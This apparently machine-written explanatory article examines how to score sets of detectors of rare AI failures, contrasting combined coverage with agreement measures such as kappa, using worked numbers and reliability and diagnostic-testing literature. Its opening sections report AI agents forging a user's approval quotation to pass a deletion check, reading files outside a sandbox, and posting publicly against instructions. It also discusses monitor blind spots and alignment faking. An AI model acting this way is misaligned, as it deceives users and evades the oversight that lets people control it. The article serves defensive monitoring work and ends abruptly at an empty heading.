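# Combined coverage and agreement as measures of imperfect detectors of rare AI failures

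## Detectors, blind spots and two ways to score a set of them

Companies that build AI systems check what those systems do, because they occasionally do something they should not. The checks may use small classifiers, probes that read a model's internal activations, language models that read transcripts, or people. Each of these is a detector, meaning anything that takes a record (such as a transcript or a single request) and either flags it or passes it. A monitor is a detector that watches an AI system's behaviour in use, training or testing.

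No detector catches every failure, and different detectors miss different ones, so developers tend to run several at once. One way to score a set of detectors is by its combined coverage, the share of all failures that at least one of them flags. Another is by agreement, which is how often two detectors give the same result on the same record, whether or not that result is correct. These scores can rank the same pairs of detectors in opposite orders, so a pair that looks trustworthy because its members often agree can have lower combined coverage than a pair that agrees less often.

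### Failures and blind spots

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case from the company's internal use. The model was working as an agent, carrying out a task through its own series of actions, when it came to a destructive operation that required the user's explicit approval. It passed the approval check by supplying a made-up quotation in which the user authorised the deletion. Anthropic found the case through offline monitoring and estimates that this sort of behaviour occurred in less than 0.01% of the completions (single outputs of the model) it monitored.

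That record is a failure because the AI system did what the detectors are meant to find, and it would be one even if nobody had noticed. The same document includes a failure that went unnoticed for a while. An outside partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment set up for the test. The partner then searched older runs and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same.

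Prevalence is the share of all records that are failures. Anthropic's figure of 0.01% is the share that its monitor surfaced. Prevalence also includes the failures that the monitor missed, and nobody knows how many there are.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 records are failures, a prevalence of 0.01%. Detector A catches 60 of the failures, and B and C catch 50 each. Each detector also raises 1,000 false alarms, which are flagged records that are not failures. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of all failures that a detector flags, so A has a recall of 60% and B and C have 50%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are failures. For A that is 60 out of 1,060, or 5.7%. A's precision is low even though it wrongly flags only about one in a thousand harmless records, because there are so many more harmless records than failures.

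A recall of 60% does not show which failures A misses, and that matters once there is a second detector. A blind spot is a kind of failure that a detector rarely or never flags. The approval check in Anthropic's case evidently had one for invented approvals, but the monitoring behind it did not. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) deliberately recreates this situation with two monitors on one agent workflow. A temporal monitor tracks the order of events, including whether a valid approval came first, while a report monitor receives only the text of an outgoing report and its destination. Alone, the report monitor let two of six unsafe requests through, because nothing in its input showed that an approval was missing or out of date. Together, the two monitors blocked all six and stopped none of the 28 safe requests. The test is tiny and scripted, so the counts are weak evidence of performance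 in real use, but the reason for the two misses is clear.

A blind spot is shared when every detector in the set has it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this is a concern. A model built to work alone for long stretches was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it also opened a public pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) on GitHub. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured the unwanted behaviour it saw from this model. OpenAI attributed this partly to many safety controls checking one action at a time, when a series of acceptable-looking steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. Adding more controls of that design would not help much, because they would share the same blind spot.

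*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a general version of this. It treats a monitor as a way of sorting situations into groups whose members the monitor cannot tell apart. An added monitor contributes something only if it separates two situations that every existing monitor groups together. Two monitors that draw the same distinctions count as one, however differently they were built. The theorem concerns what monitors could distinguish in principle. Real detectors also make errors on cases they could have got right, and the only way to measure those errors is to count them.

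A and B mostly catch different failures. They share 20 catches and one false alarm. C catches 50 failures, all of which A also catches, and A and C share 900 false alarms.

### Ways to combine detectors

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, go through the rules that medicine uses for combining tests, and the same rules apply to detectors of AI failures. The OR rule, or "believe the positive", flags a record if any detector flags it. The AND rule, or "believe the negative", flags it only if all of them do. Here is what those two rules do to the example:

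| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Records flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 90 | 1,999 | 2,089 | 4.3% |
| A or C | 60 | 1,100 | 1,160 | 5.2% |
| A and B | 20 | 1 | 21 | 95% |
| A and C | 50 | 900 | 950 | 5.3% |

The 90 is 60 plus 50, minus the 20 that both A and B caught. Of those 90, A has 40 unique catches (confirmed failures that only one detector in the set flags) and B has 30. C has none when it runs beside A, so including it adds 100 false alarms and no confirmed failures that A missed.

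Flagging a case whenever any detector flags it can never lower recall, but it can add false alarms. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, the false-alarm rate of a pair is at most the sum of the two separate rates. A and B together nearly reach that limit, with 1,999 false alarms against a maximum of 2,000.

Real tests show the same trade-off. *Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions* used individual results from Chagas disease tests on pregnant women in Colombia to model how pairs of tests would have performed. Flagging a woman when either test was positive gave recalls between 92.4% and 98.7%. Running the tests one after the other lowered recall to between 86.1% and 96.2%, but cleared at least 99.7% of the healthy women. The either-test rule cleared as few as 97.5%. A rate of 99.7% is very good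 for a disease clinic, but over a million AI records with 100 failures, it would still mean about 3,000 false alarms.

Three or more detectors can also be combined by majority vote. In the example, A, B and C together catch 90 failures if any one flag is enough, but a majority vote catches only 50 to 60, depending on how B's catches overlap with C's. It misses all 30 failures that only B flags, because A and C outvote B on them.

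Detectors can also be arranged in a cascade, in which a second stage reviews only what the first stage flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on detecting objects in images, where a fast first layer rejected most of the negatives and left the heavier computation for the uncertain cases. This can save a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model past its safeguards. A small classifier reads all the traffic and sends about 10% of it to a second classifier roughly three times the size.

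A confirming cascade, where the second stage can only uphold or dismiss the first stage's flags, catches only the failures that both stages catch. This is the same result as the AND rule, but the second stage reads fewer records. People often call such an arrangement layered, which is misleading because the second stage can't catch what the first lets through. If A goes first, B reads 1,060 records instead of a million, and the cascade catches 20 failures, compared with 60 for A alone. B could have caught another 30, but they never reach it because A misses them. Fanshawe and colleagues point out the same problem in medical testing, where a miss by the first test keeps the second from being run, however sensitive it may be.

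The cascade raises precision but lowers recall. *Agentic Security* (2026) works through a case with a prevalence of 5%. The first stage has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless records; the second has a recall of 85% and wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are independent, adding the second stage raises precision from 0.14 to 0.57 and lowers recall from 90% to 76.5%. The resulting precision depends heavily on prevalence. At the running example's prevalence of 0.01%, only about one in every 390 records flagged by the same two stages would be a failure.

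*Escalate or Close* (2026) tests cascades that screen web requests for attacks, and shows that a first stage can filter out many attacks that the second stage would have escalated. Each first stage forwarded the 20% of traffic that it ranked as most suspicious. On one family of attacks held out of the training data, the second-stage model working alone escalated 99%. The cascade escalated 19% when the first stage was a simple n-gram model, which scores short runs of text, 79% when it was ModernBERT, a small language model, and 97% when it was a set of rules. The rules had a different blind spot. With them as the first stage, the cascade escalated only 29% of authentication bypasses, most of which the rules had scored zero.

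*WebOverlay* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results from cascades for finding overlays on web pages. Halving the traffic to the second stage lost roughly a third of the true overlays, and the paper recommends running the better model on everything unless peak load makes that impossible.

In some cascades, the second stage can do more than confirm what the first stage flagged. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a design that sends on the records for which a probe is least confident, whether the probe would flag or pass them, and averages the two stages' scores. The second stage can then catch a failure that the probe would narrowly have passed, but it never receives the failures that the probe passed with high confidence.

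Developers usually put up with a confirming stage because they can review only a limited number of flagged records, called the alarm budget. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's second-stage pipeline filters out false positives and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read. At that pace, researchers would need about 42 weeks to read the 2,089 records flagged by A or B, but less than a week to read the 21 flagged by both.

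The better partner for A also depends on the rule. If any flag counts, A catches 90 failures with B and 60 with C. In a confirming cascade, A keeps 50 failures with C and 20 with B, though C removes few of the false alarms. Combined coverage is a fair score for a set only when a flag from any member is enough to get a record reviewed.

### What an evaluator can see

Suppose any flag counts, and an evaluator has to choose between B and C as a partner for A. The choice is easy if the evaluator knows which cases are the 100 failures, but otherwise the evaluator has only the flags to choose by.

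Judged by the flags alone, C looks very good because it agrees closely with A. Of the 1,160 records that A or C flagged, both flagged 950, or 82%. Of the 2,089 that A or B flagged, both flagged only 21, or 1%. However, 30 of the 1,029 records that B flagged and A did not are failures that A missed. The rest are false alarms, and an evaluator who saw only the flags might reasonably take all 1,029 for noise. The 100 records that C flagged and A did not are all false alarms.

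Rarity distorts the comparison further, because both detectors in each pair pass almost every record. A and B both pass 997,911 of the million records, and A and C both pass 998,840. Counted over all records, A agrees with B 99.79% of the time and with C 99.98% of the time, which look nearly the same. A detector that never flagged anything would agree with A on 99.89% of records, more than B does. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so it gives no credit for flagging nothing, but it still puts C far ahead of B.

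Reviewing the flagged records would be enough to rank the pairs, provided the reviewers recognise a failure when they read one. They would find 90 failures among the records flagged by A or B and 60 among those flagged by A or C. They would not learn that there are 100 failures in total, because the rest are joint misses, failures that no detector in the set flags. To find one of the 10 that A and B both miss, a reviewer would have to read an average of about 100,000 randomly chosen records that neither detector flagged.

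Evaluators can get around this by scoring detectors on records with reference labels, which are verdicts they treat as true, or on records where they have deliberately planted a known number of failures. Both methods give them a denominator, but only for the kinds of failure that somebody knew to label or plant.

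## What decides how many failures a set catches

Detector A catches 60% of the failures and detector B catches 50%, but those two rates don't determine how many the detectors catch together. Combined coverage is one minus the joint-miss rate, which is the share of failures that both detectors miss.

### The joint-miss rate of a pair

Take the 100 failures in the running example and score each one 1 if A misses it and 0 if A catches it. Then do the same for B. The average of A's scores is its miss rate, 0.4, and the average of B's is 0.5. If you multiply the two scores for each failure, the product is 1 only where both detectors missed, so the average of the products is the joint-miss rate. The covariance of the misses is, by definition, the average of the products minus the product of the averages. Rearranging that gives:

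joint-miss rate = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance of the misses

This holds for any pair of detectors, however they work. The covariance is zero when the misses are independent, meaning a miss by A does not change the chance of a miss by B.

| Pair | Product of miss rates | Covariance | Joint misses | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and an independent partner with 50% recall | 20% | 0 | 20% | 80% |
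| A and B | 20% | −10 points | 10% | 90% |
| A and C | 20% | +20 points | 40% | 60% |

B misses 10 of the 40 failures that A misses, and C misses all 40. The calculation uses only failures, because a covariance over all one million records would also reflect how the detectors treat harmless records, which doesn't affect coverage.

The recalls do set some limits on combined coverage. Two detectors can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, and they must share some misses if their miss rates add up to more than 100%. A and B could therefore jointly miss anywhere from 0% to 40% of failures, so their combined coverage could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. A larger set's coverage is at least the recall of its best member and at most the sum of all the recalls, capped at 100%.

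C is therefore the worst possible partner for A among detectors with 50% recall. B is good but not ideal, since an ideal partner with that recall would catch all 40 of A's misses, plus 10 failures that A also catches.

Evaluators often rescale the covariance into a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between misses is −0.41 for A and B and 0.82 for A and C. The 0.82 is the highest value that the recalls of A and C allow, so C adds nothing to what A catches, even though the correlation is below 1.

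### Why separately built detectors miss together

Detectors built by different people are not necessarily independent. For critical systems, software engineers had several teams write the same program separately and ran the versions side by side, hoping they would not fail on the same input. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the versions would tend to fail together even if the teams never spoke to each other.

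Their model starts from the whole population of programs that programmers might write to one specification. Each input has an intensity, which later authors call its difficulty: the share of those programs that would fail on it. Two teams working separately amount to two random draws from the population. On any particular input the draws are independent, so the chance that both programs fail is the difficulty squared. The chance of a joint failure on a randomly chosen input is the average of those squares, which works out as:

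chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only in this case.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with five inputs and four possible programs. One input makes up 99% of the traffic, and every program handles it correctly. Most of the failures come from two rare inputs, which a randomly chosen program gets wrong with probability 60% and 70%. Overall, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together about 0.003% of the time (0.58% squared), but the true figure is 0.37%, roughly 110 times higher. Adding a second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures.

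The same reasoning applies to detectors, with failures in place of inputs. Suppose that 50 of the 100 failures are easy and 50 are hard, and that a detector built by some method has a 10% chance of missing each easy failure and a 90% chance of missing each hard one. Each detector misses half the failures on average. If two detectors are built separately by this method, an average of 41% of the failures will get past both detectors, compared with 25% if their misses were independent. A failure that one detector misses is probably hard, so the other has an 82% chance of missing it too.

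John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the results overwhelmingly rejected it. Groups of three that needed two correct members were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions. It is therefore hard to judge a particular set from an average over a population, and the Eckhardt-Lee model has the same limitation.

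### Deliberately different methods

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions built by different methods. Each input has a separate difficulty for each method, and the covariance between the two sets of difficulties replaces the variance in the earlier formula. The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

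Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this to finding software faults, which is much closer to detecting AI failures. They used data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. After exclusions, the data covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested how the program behaved.

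| Share of planted faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| A checker and a tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| A checker and a tester, from the fault-by-fault data | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |

In Program 2, a tester and a checker together missed fewer faults than they would have if their misses were independent. One fault was missed by 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers, and another by 28% of testers and 81% of checkers. In Program 1, a tester and a checker did very slightly worse than independent misses would predict, but still better than two testers or two checkers. So a second method can be worth adding even when its misses correlate positively with those of the first.

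The experiment was small and did not observe students working in pairs. The joint figures come from multiplying the miss rates for each fault and averaging the results, which assumes that two people looking for the same fault succeed or fail independently.

The data also show how much a detector's recall depends on which failures occur. Four of the 16 faults involved train subroutes, which are part of how the signalling code represents permitted routes. Checkers missed 70% of these and testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. Checking is the better single method when subroute faults make up a quarter of the total, as they did here. If they made up half, testing would be better, missing 42% of faults compared with 52% for checking. The mixed pair's joint misses would hardly change, rising from 18.8% to 19.4%.

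On that half-and-half mix, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that two testers would narrowly beat the mixed pair, jointly missing 19.2% of faults, even though the covariance between the methods is negative. But the calculation treats all faults of one type as equally hard, which they point out makes a repeated method look better than it is. Entering the 16 faults separately, with the same weights, raises the two testers' joint misses to about 23% and leaves the mixed pair's at about 19%.

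### When both detectors are very reliable

A small covariance matters far more when the miss rates are low. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) discusses safety systems in which either of two channels can make the system safe. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, independence would give one joint failure in a million demands. A covariance of one in 100,000 would make joint failures 11 times as common, and no amount of testing each channel separately would reveal it.

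Their main example is the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary channel contains about 100,000 lines of software and is too complex for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler. Either channel can shut down the reactor, so the pair follows the OR rule.

Littlewood and Rushby show that the two channels' probabilities can be multiplied if the assessor estimates the probability that the simple channel has any design fault at all, instead of how often it fails. Whether the simple channel has a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a failure of the complex channel on one demand gives no information about it. If this probability and the complex channel's probability of failure are both known, their product is an upper limit on the chance that the system fails. It is an upper limit because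 the argument assumes that a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does. In practice the assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and the uncertainties about them may be correlated.

This seems unlikely to apply to a classifier or a language model reading transcripts, since nobody could credibly claim that either is perfect. A simple rule might qualify for one narrow kind of failure, but it would not protect against other kinds. An example is a check that blocks any deletion without an approval recorded outside the AI system's control.

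### Three or more detectors

With three detectors, even complete information about every pair is not enough to fix the joint-miss rate. Take three new detectors that each miss half the failures, and suppose that every pair is independent, so that any two jointly miss 25%. All of the following are possible:

| Missed by none | Missed by exactly one | Missed by exactly two | Missed by all three | Combined coverage |
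|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

In each row, the failures missed by one or two detectors are split evenly among the three. Only the middle row describes three fully independent detectors. The number of detectors that miss a failure is always even in the top row and always odd in the bottom row. One detector's result gives no information about another's in any row, but in the top and bottom rows any two results determine the third. An evaluator who calculated only pairwise correlations would get zero in every row and could not tell 100% coverage from 75%.

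The top and bottom rows come from a proof in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). The general result is that, for three or more members, individual error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them are wrong together. Chen says that the mathematics is classical, and Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted in 1985 that a single correlation coefficient could describe coincident failures. Pairwise figures are still useful. If three detectors each miss 50% of failures, the share missed by all three can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and knowing that every pair is independent narrows the range to between 0% and 25%.

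Chen's paper studies how to choose between answers from several language models. Any method that picks one model's answer must be wrong when all the models are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus the joint-error rate. Reaching that limit would require knowing which model to trust on each question. Detectors combined under the OR rule reach the equivalent limit automatically, because one correct flag is enough to catch a failure.

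Joint misses can also persist because a common cause defeats every member at once. For example, a log that leaves out one of an AI system's actions would defeat every detector that relied on it. Chen models the share of cases on which all members fail together and the rate at which each fails independently on the rest. Suppose that a common cause hides 10% of failures from every detector, and that each detector misses 40% of the rest. Each detector then misses 46% of failures overall.

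| Detectors in the set | Joint misses with the common cause | Joint misses if fully independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.04% |

Although the correlation between any two of these detectors is only 0.13, their shared weakness accounts for nearly all the joint misses in a set of ten. It makes little difference in a set of two. Adding more detectors with that weakness cannot raise coverage above 90%.

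Allowing for the pairwise correlation doesn't solve this. Chen considers a standard statistical model, the single-factor Gaussian copula, in which one shared influence makes all members somewhat more or less likely to err. When fitted to the pairwise correlation, the copula gives the right joint-error rate for two members, but as the set grows, its prediction falls towards zero while the true rate levels off at the common-cause share. When Chen tested 67 language models on mathematics problems, they made more joint errors than the copula predicted.

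### Do AI safety techniques share their weaknesses?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask a similar question about techniques for making AI systems safe in the first place. Many developers and researchers favour defence in depth, using several protections so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai consider ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but it is still 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, because nine of the ten then add no protection.

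To judge where real techniques fall between these extremes, they compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. For example, AI systems might learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, systems might collude with each other, or judging a piece of work might be about as hard as producing it.

Three of the techniques share almost all their failure modes: reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings steer a model's training; a version in which an AI system gives the ratings; and weak-to-strong generalisation, where a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. All three work within the same standard training process and rely on a person or AI system that can judge the model's output. In Dung and Mai's table, human feedback differs from the other two only in avoiding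 the risk of collusion.

Dung and Mai find the combination of debate and representation engineering more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns in a model's internal activations, so it does not depend on anyone judging the output. In the table, the two methods share only one failure mode, which is that a model may carry its safety training over to new situations in dangerous ways. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

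This is a conceptual analysis without measurements. The table's entries are the authors' judgements, which they call exploratory and uncertain, and some do not match the text. The table marks iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for AI systems to solve, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, so it does not directly concern detectors.

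Two techniques that share a failure mode may not fail together. Both might be vulnerable to deceptive systems, for example, but fail against different ones. A shared mode is a reason to suspect a positive covariance, but the table contains no probabilities for calculating its size. For someone choosing detectors, the table is most useful as a reminder to check what each one relies on, since two that look unrelated may depend on the same thing.

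### Comparing sets at an equal alarm budget

Coverage means little without the number of records flagged. A detector that flags all million records has 100% coverage and is useless, because reviewers would have to read everything. Under the OR rule, the larger set will always score at least as well as the smaller one if the comparison ignores the extra flags.

Adding B to A catches 30 more failures, but it also almost doubles the number of records to review, from 1,060 to 2,089. Most classifiers and probes give each record a score and flag those above a threshold, so a fair test of B would compare adding it with lowering A's threshold until A alone flags 2,089 records. If A's 1,029 extra flags included more than 30 of the 40 failures it originally missed, lowering its threshold would be better than adding B.

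That is one failure in every 34 extra flags. A's original flags contained one in 18, but those were the records it rated most suspicious, and the next thousand would normally contain a smaller share of failures. The recalls and overlaps in the example aren't enough to determine whether that share would reach one in 34. Finding out would require loosening A's threshold on records with known failures and counting the extra catches. C adds 100 flags and no catches, so loosening A by 100 flags would be better than adding C if it caught even one more failure.

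If the alarm budget can't grow, adding B may reduce the number of failures caught. Suppose reviewers have time for only 1,060 records. They would find 60 failures by reading all of A's flags, but only about 46 by reading a random 1,060 of the 2,089 records flagged by A or B. B would help at that budget only if the developer tightened both thresholds and B's strongest flags contained more failures than the weakest flags of A that they replaced.

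Some detectors, such as a person who answers yes or no, have no threshold to loosen. For them, the fair comparison is between adding a different kind of reviewer and adding a second reviewer of the same kind. The railway experiment does this by comparing a checker and a tester with two checkers. Littlewood and colleagues prove more generally that if applying either method twice would leave the same share of faults undetected, applying each once leaves fewer, provided that the faults that are hard to detect are not exactly the same for both methods. Their result holds the amount of searching equal, but not the number of false alarms, so adding a second method that raised many more false alarms could still catch fewer faults than repeating the first when false alarms are held equal.

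For detectors that do have thresholds, the benefit of loosening A's threshold depends largely on why A missed its 40 failures. If they scored just below the cut-off, a looser threshold would catch them with few additional flags. If they are of a kind A cannot detect, A may have given them the same low scores as ordinary harmless records. To catch the authentication bypasses that the rules in *Escalate or Close* scored zero, for example, a threshold would have to be loose enough to flag every request. A second detector that looked for something else might catch them with few additional flags.

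## What agreement measures when failures are rare

Every calculation in the previous section required knowing which records were failures. An evaluator can measure agreement without that knowledge, by running two detectors over the same million records and counting the matching verdicts. This makes agreement easy to measure, and tempting to use in place of coverage when labels are expensive.

### Raw agreement, kappa and positive agreement

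The usual measures of agreement all come from the same four counts. In the running example, they are:

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 21 | 950 |
| Only A flags | 1,039 | 110 |
| Only the partner flags | 1,029 | 100 |
| Both pass | 997,911 | 998,840 |

Raw agreement is the share of records on which the two verdicts match, the 99.79% and 99.98% given earlier.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

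kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each detector raised the same number of flags but picked the records at random. A flags 1,060 records and B flags 1,050, so random picking would make them disagree on about 2,108 records and agree on the rest. Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreements. A and B disagree on 2,068 records, so their kappa is 0.02, barely above the zero expected from random flagging. A and C disagree on 210, so their kappa is 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

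Positive agreement leaves out the records that both detectors pass. It is twice the number of records that both flag, divided by the total number of flags from the two detectors. That gives 42 out of 2,110, or 2%, for A and B, and 1,900 out of 2,110, or 90%, for A and C. (The 82% given earlier for A and C counted each shared record once instead of twice.) Positive agreement is almost equal to kappa here because kappa approaches it as the records that both detectors pass outnumber the rest. When flags are rare, an evaluator could report positive agreement instead of kappa because it is easier to explain.

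### Why kappa mostly reflects false alarms

Kappa ranks C far above B as a partner for A, although B adds more coverage. Splitting the records into failures and harmless ones shows why:

| Records | Raw agreement, A and B | Kappa, A and B | Raw agreement, A and C | Kappa, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 99.79% | 0.02 | 99.98% | 0.90 |
| 999,900 harmless records | 99.80% | 0.00 | 99.98% | 0.90 |
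| 100 failures | 30% | −0.4 | 90% | 0.8 |

The kappa for all records is almost the same as the kappa for harmless records. About 94% of each detector's flags are false alarms, so agreement between two detectors depends almost entirely on whether they raise the same false alarms.

Kappa calculated on the failures alone equals twice the covariance of the two detectors' misses, divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For A and B, the covariance is −10 percentage points and the chance disagreement is 50%, which gives a kappa of −0.4. An evaluator who knows both recalls and this kappa can work out the combined coverage exactly, and for given recalls, a lower kappa means higher coverage. But calculating this kappa requires knowing which records are failures, and an evaluator who knows that can count how many the pair caught.

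It would be a mistake to conclude that a low kappa over all records means high coverage. Suppose the detectors catch the same failures as before, but the number of false alarms they share changes:

| Pair | Shared false alarms | Kappa over all records | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.02 | 90% |
| A and B | 900 | 0.87 | 90% |
| A and C | 1 | 0.05 | 60% |
| A and C | 900 | 0.90 | 60% |

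Kappa can be high or low at either level of coverage. In the running example, kappa ranks the pairs in the wrong order because C happens to share A's false alarms and B doesn't.

Kappa also depends on which records the evaluator includes. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that non-random sampling can substantially bias an estimate of agreement. For example, an evaluator might save time by comparing A and C only on the 1,160 records that at least one of them flagged. Kappa would then be −0.10, compared with 0.90 on the full million records.

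### The effect of prevalence

Kappa can also change with the proportion of positive cases, even if the detectors stay the same. If two observers agree on 90% of cases and each says yes half the time, their kappa is 0.8. If they still agree on 90% but each says yes only 10% of the time, kappa drops to 0.44, because two observers who nearly always say no will often agree by chance. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* therefore suggests balancing positive and negative cases when planning a study of repeatability.

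That advice is sensible for a study of observers, but the resulting kappa describes the balanced sample and may not apply to real traffic. If half of all records were failures and A and B kept the same recalls, overlaps and false-alarm rates, their kappa would be 0.12 instead of 0.02, while their combined coverage would still be 90%. In a test with planted failures, the tester chooses the prevalence and so partly determines the kappa.

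Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, works out the effect for two raters who err independently and who are each as accurate on positive cases as on negative ones. Kappa then falls to zero as prevalence approaches 0% or 100%, however accurate the raters are. For two detectors that are right 90% of the time, Gwet's formula gives these values:

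| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 82% | 0.0007 |

At the lowest prevalence, nearly every flag is a false alarm, and independent false alarms coincide only by chance.

Gwet also gives an example of a paradox that Cicchetti and Feinstein described in 1990, in which raw agreement is high but kappa is low. Two raters sort 125 people into two categories and agree on 118, or 94%, yet their kappa is slightly below zero. One rater puts two people in the rare category, and the other puts five different people there. Gwet considers the low kappa a defect, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure how consistently the raters sort people overall. But if the rare category were failures, a kappa of about zero would fairly describe how well the raters agreed on which cases were failures.

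### Proposed repairs

Statisticians have proposed several corrections for this effect. In 1993, Byrt, Bishop and Carlin adjusted kappa for prevalence and for any difference in how often the two raters say yes, an approach covered in the online notes *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations*. With two categories, the fully adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. This is the same formula as the G-index, a 1964 measure that Gwet also discusses.

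Gwet's alternative, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that a rater either knows the right category and chooses it, or guesses at random, so raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses. The more evenly the verdicts divide between the categories, the more guessing AC1 estimates. Since A, B and C each pass about 99.9% of records, AC1 puts chance agreement at 0.2%, while kappa puts it at 99.8%.

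| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99.79% | 99.98% |
| Kappa | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Positive agreement | 2% | 90% |
| Fully adjusted kappa | 0.996 | 0.9996 |
| AC1 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |
| Combined coverage | 90% | 60% |

Both corrections give the two pairs nearly identical scores, which was also the problem with raw agreement. AC1 also assumes that detectors share no blind spots. A and C both mark the same 40 failures as passes, but under AC1's model those verdicts are correct if neither detector was guessing.

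No agreement measure can show whether B finds failures that A misses, because every such measure uses only the four counts. Suppose the 30 failures among the records that only B flagged turned out to be harmless. B would then add nothing to A, but the four counts and any measure calculated from them would stay the same.

### What the FDA recommends

Medical regulators face the same problem when a new diagnostic test arrives and nobody can reliably tell who has the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting agreement with another test only when there is no reference standard, meaning the best available method for establishing who has the condition, and none can be constructed. If a reference standard exists, the manufacturer should use it on every patient or, if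 that is impractical, use it on some of them and correct the estimates accordingly. If none exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one.

Even then, it discourages the use of overall agreement or kappa alone, and calls for the table of four counts along with two percentages. One of these, positive percent agreement, is the share of the comparison test's positives that the new test also calls positive. Unlike the positive agreement defined above, it depends on which test is the comparison. For example, A flags 90.5% of the records that C flags, while C flags 89.6% of those that A flags.

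The guidance illustrates the danger with 220 patients who each take a new test and an older one. The tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%, but both are wrong on seven of these, missing six people who have the condition and giving a positive result to one who doesn't. Agreement also depends on prevalence. If there were four times as many healthy patients and both tests behaved the same way, overall agreement would rise to 97.5%, while positive percent agreement would fall from 90.9% to 76.8%.

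A common shortcut is to investigate only the cases where two tests disagree and assume that both are right wherever they agree. The FDA calls this discrepant resolution and advises against using it to estimate accuracy. In the FDA's example, this method raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, but settling the disagreements by coin toss would also have raised it.

When failures are rare, the shortcut can greatly overstate recall. A reviewer who used it on A and C would read the 210 records on which they disagree, find 10 failures, and assume that the 950 records flagged by both were failures too. Of these 960 apparent failures, A would seem to have caught all and C 99%, but their true recalls are 60% and 50%. For A and B, the same method would give recalls of 67% and 56%, which are also too high, but by much less.

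The FDA's remedy is to check at least some of the cases where the tests agree. This is easy enough for records that both detectors flag, but much harder for records that both pass, because joint misses are rare among them.

### What agreement is good for

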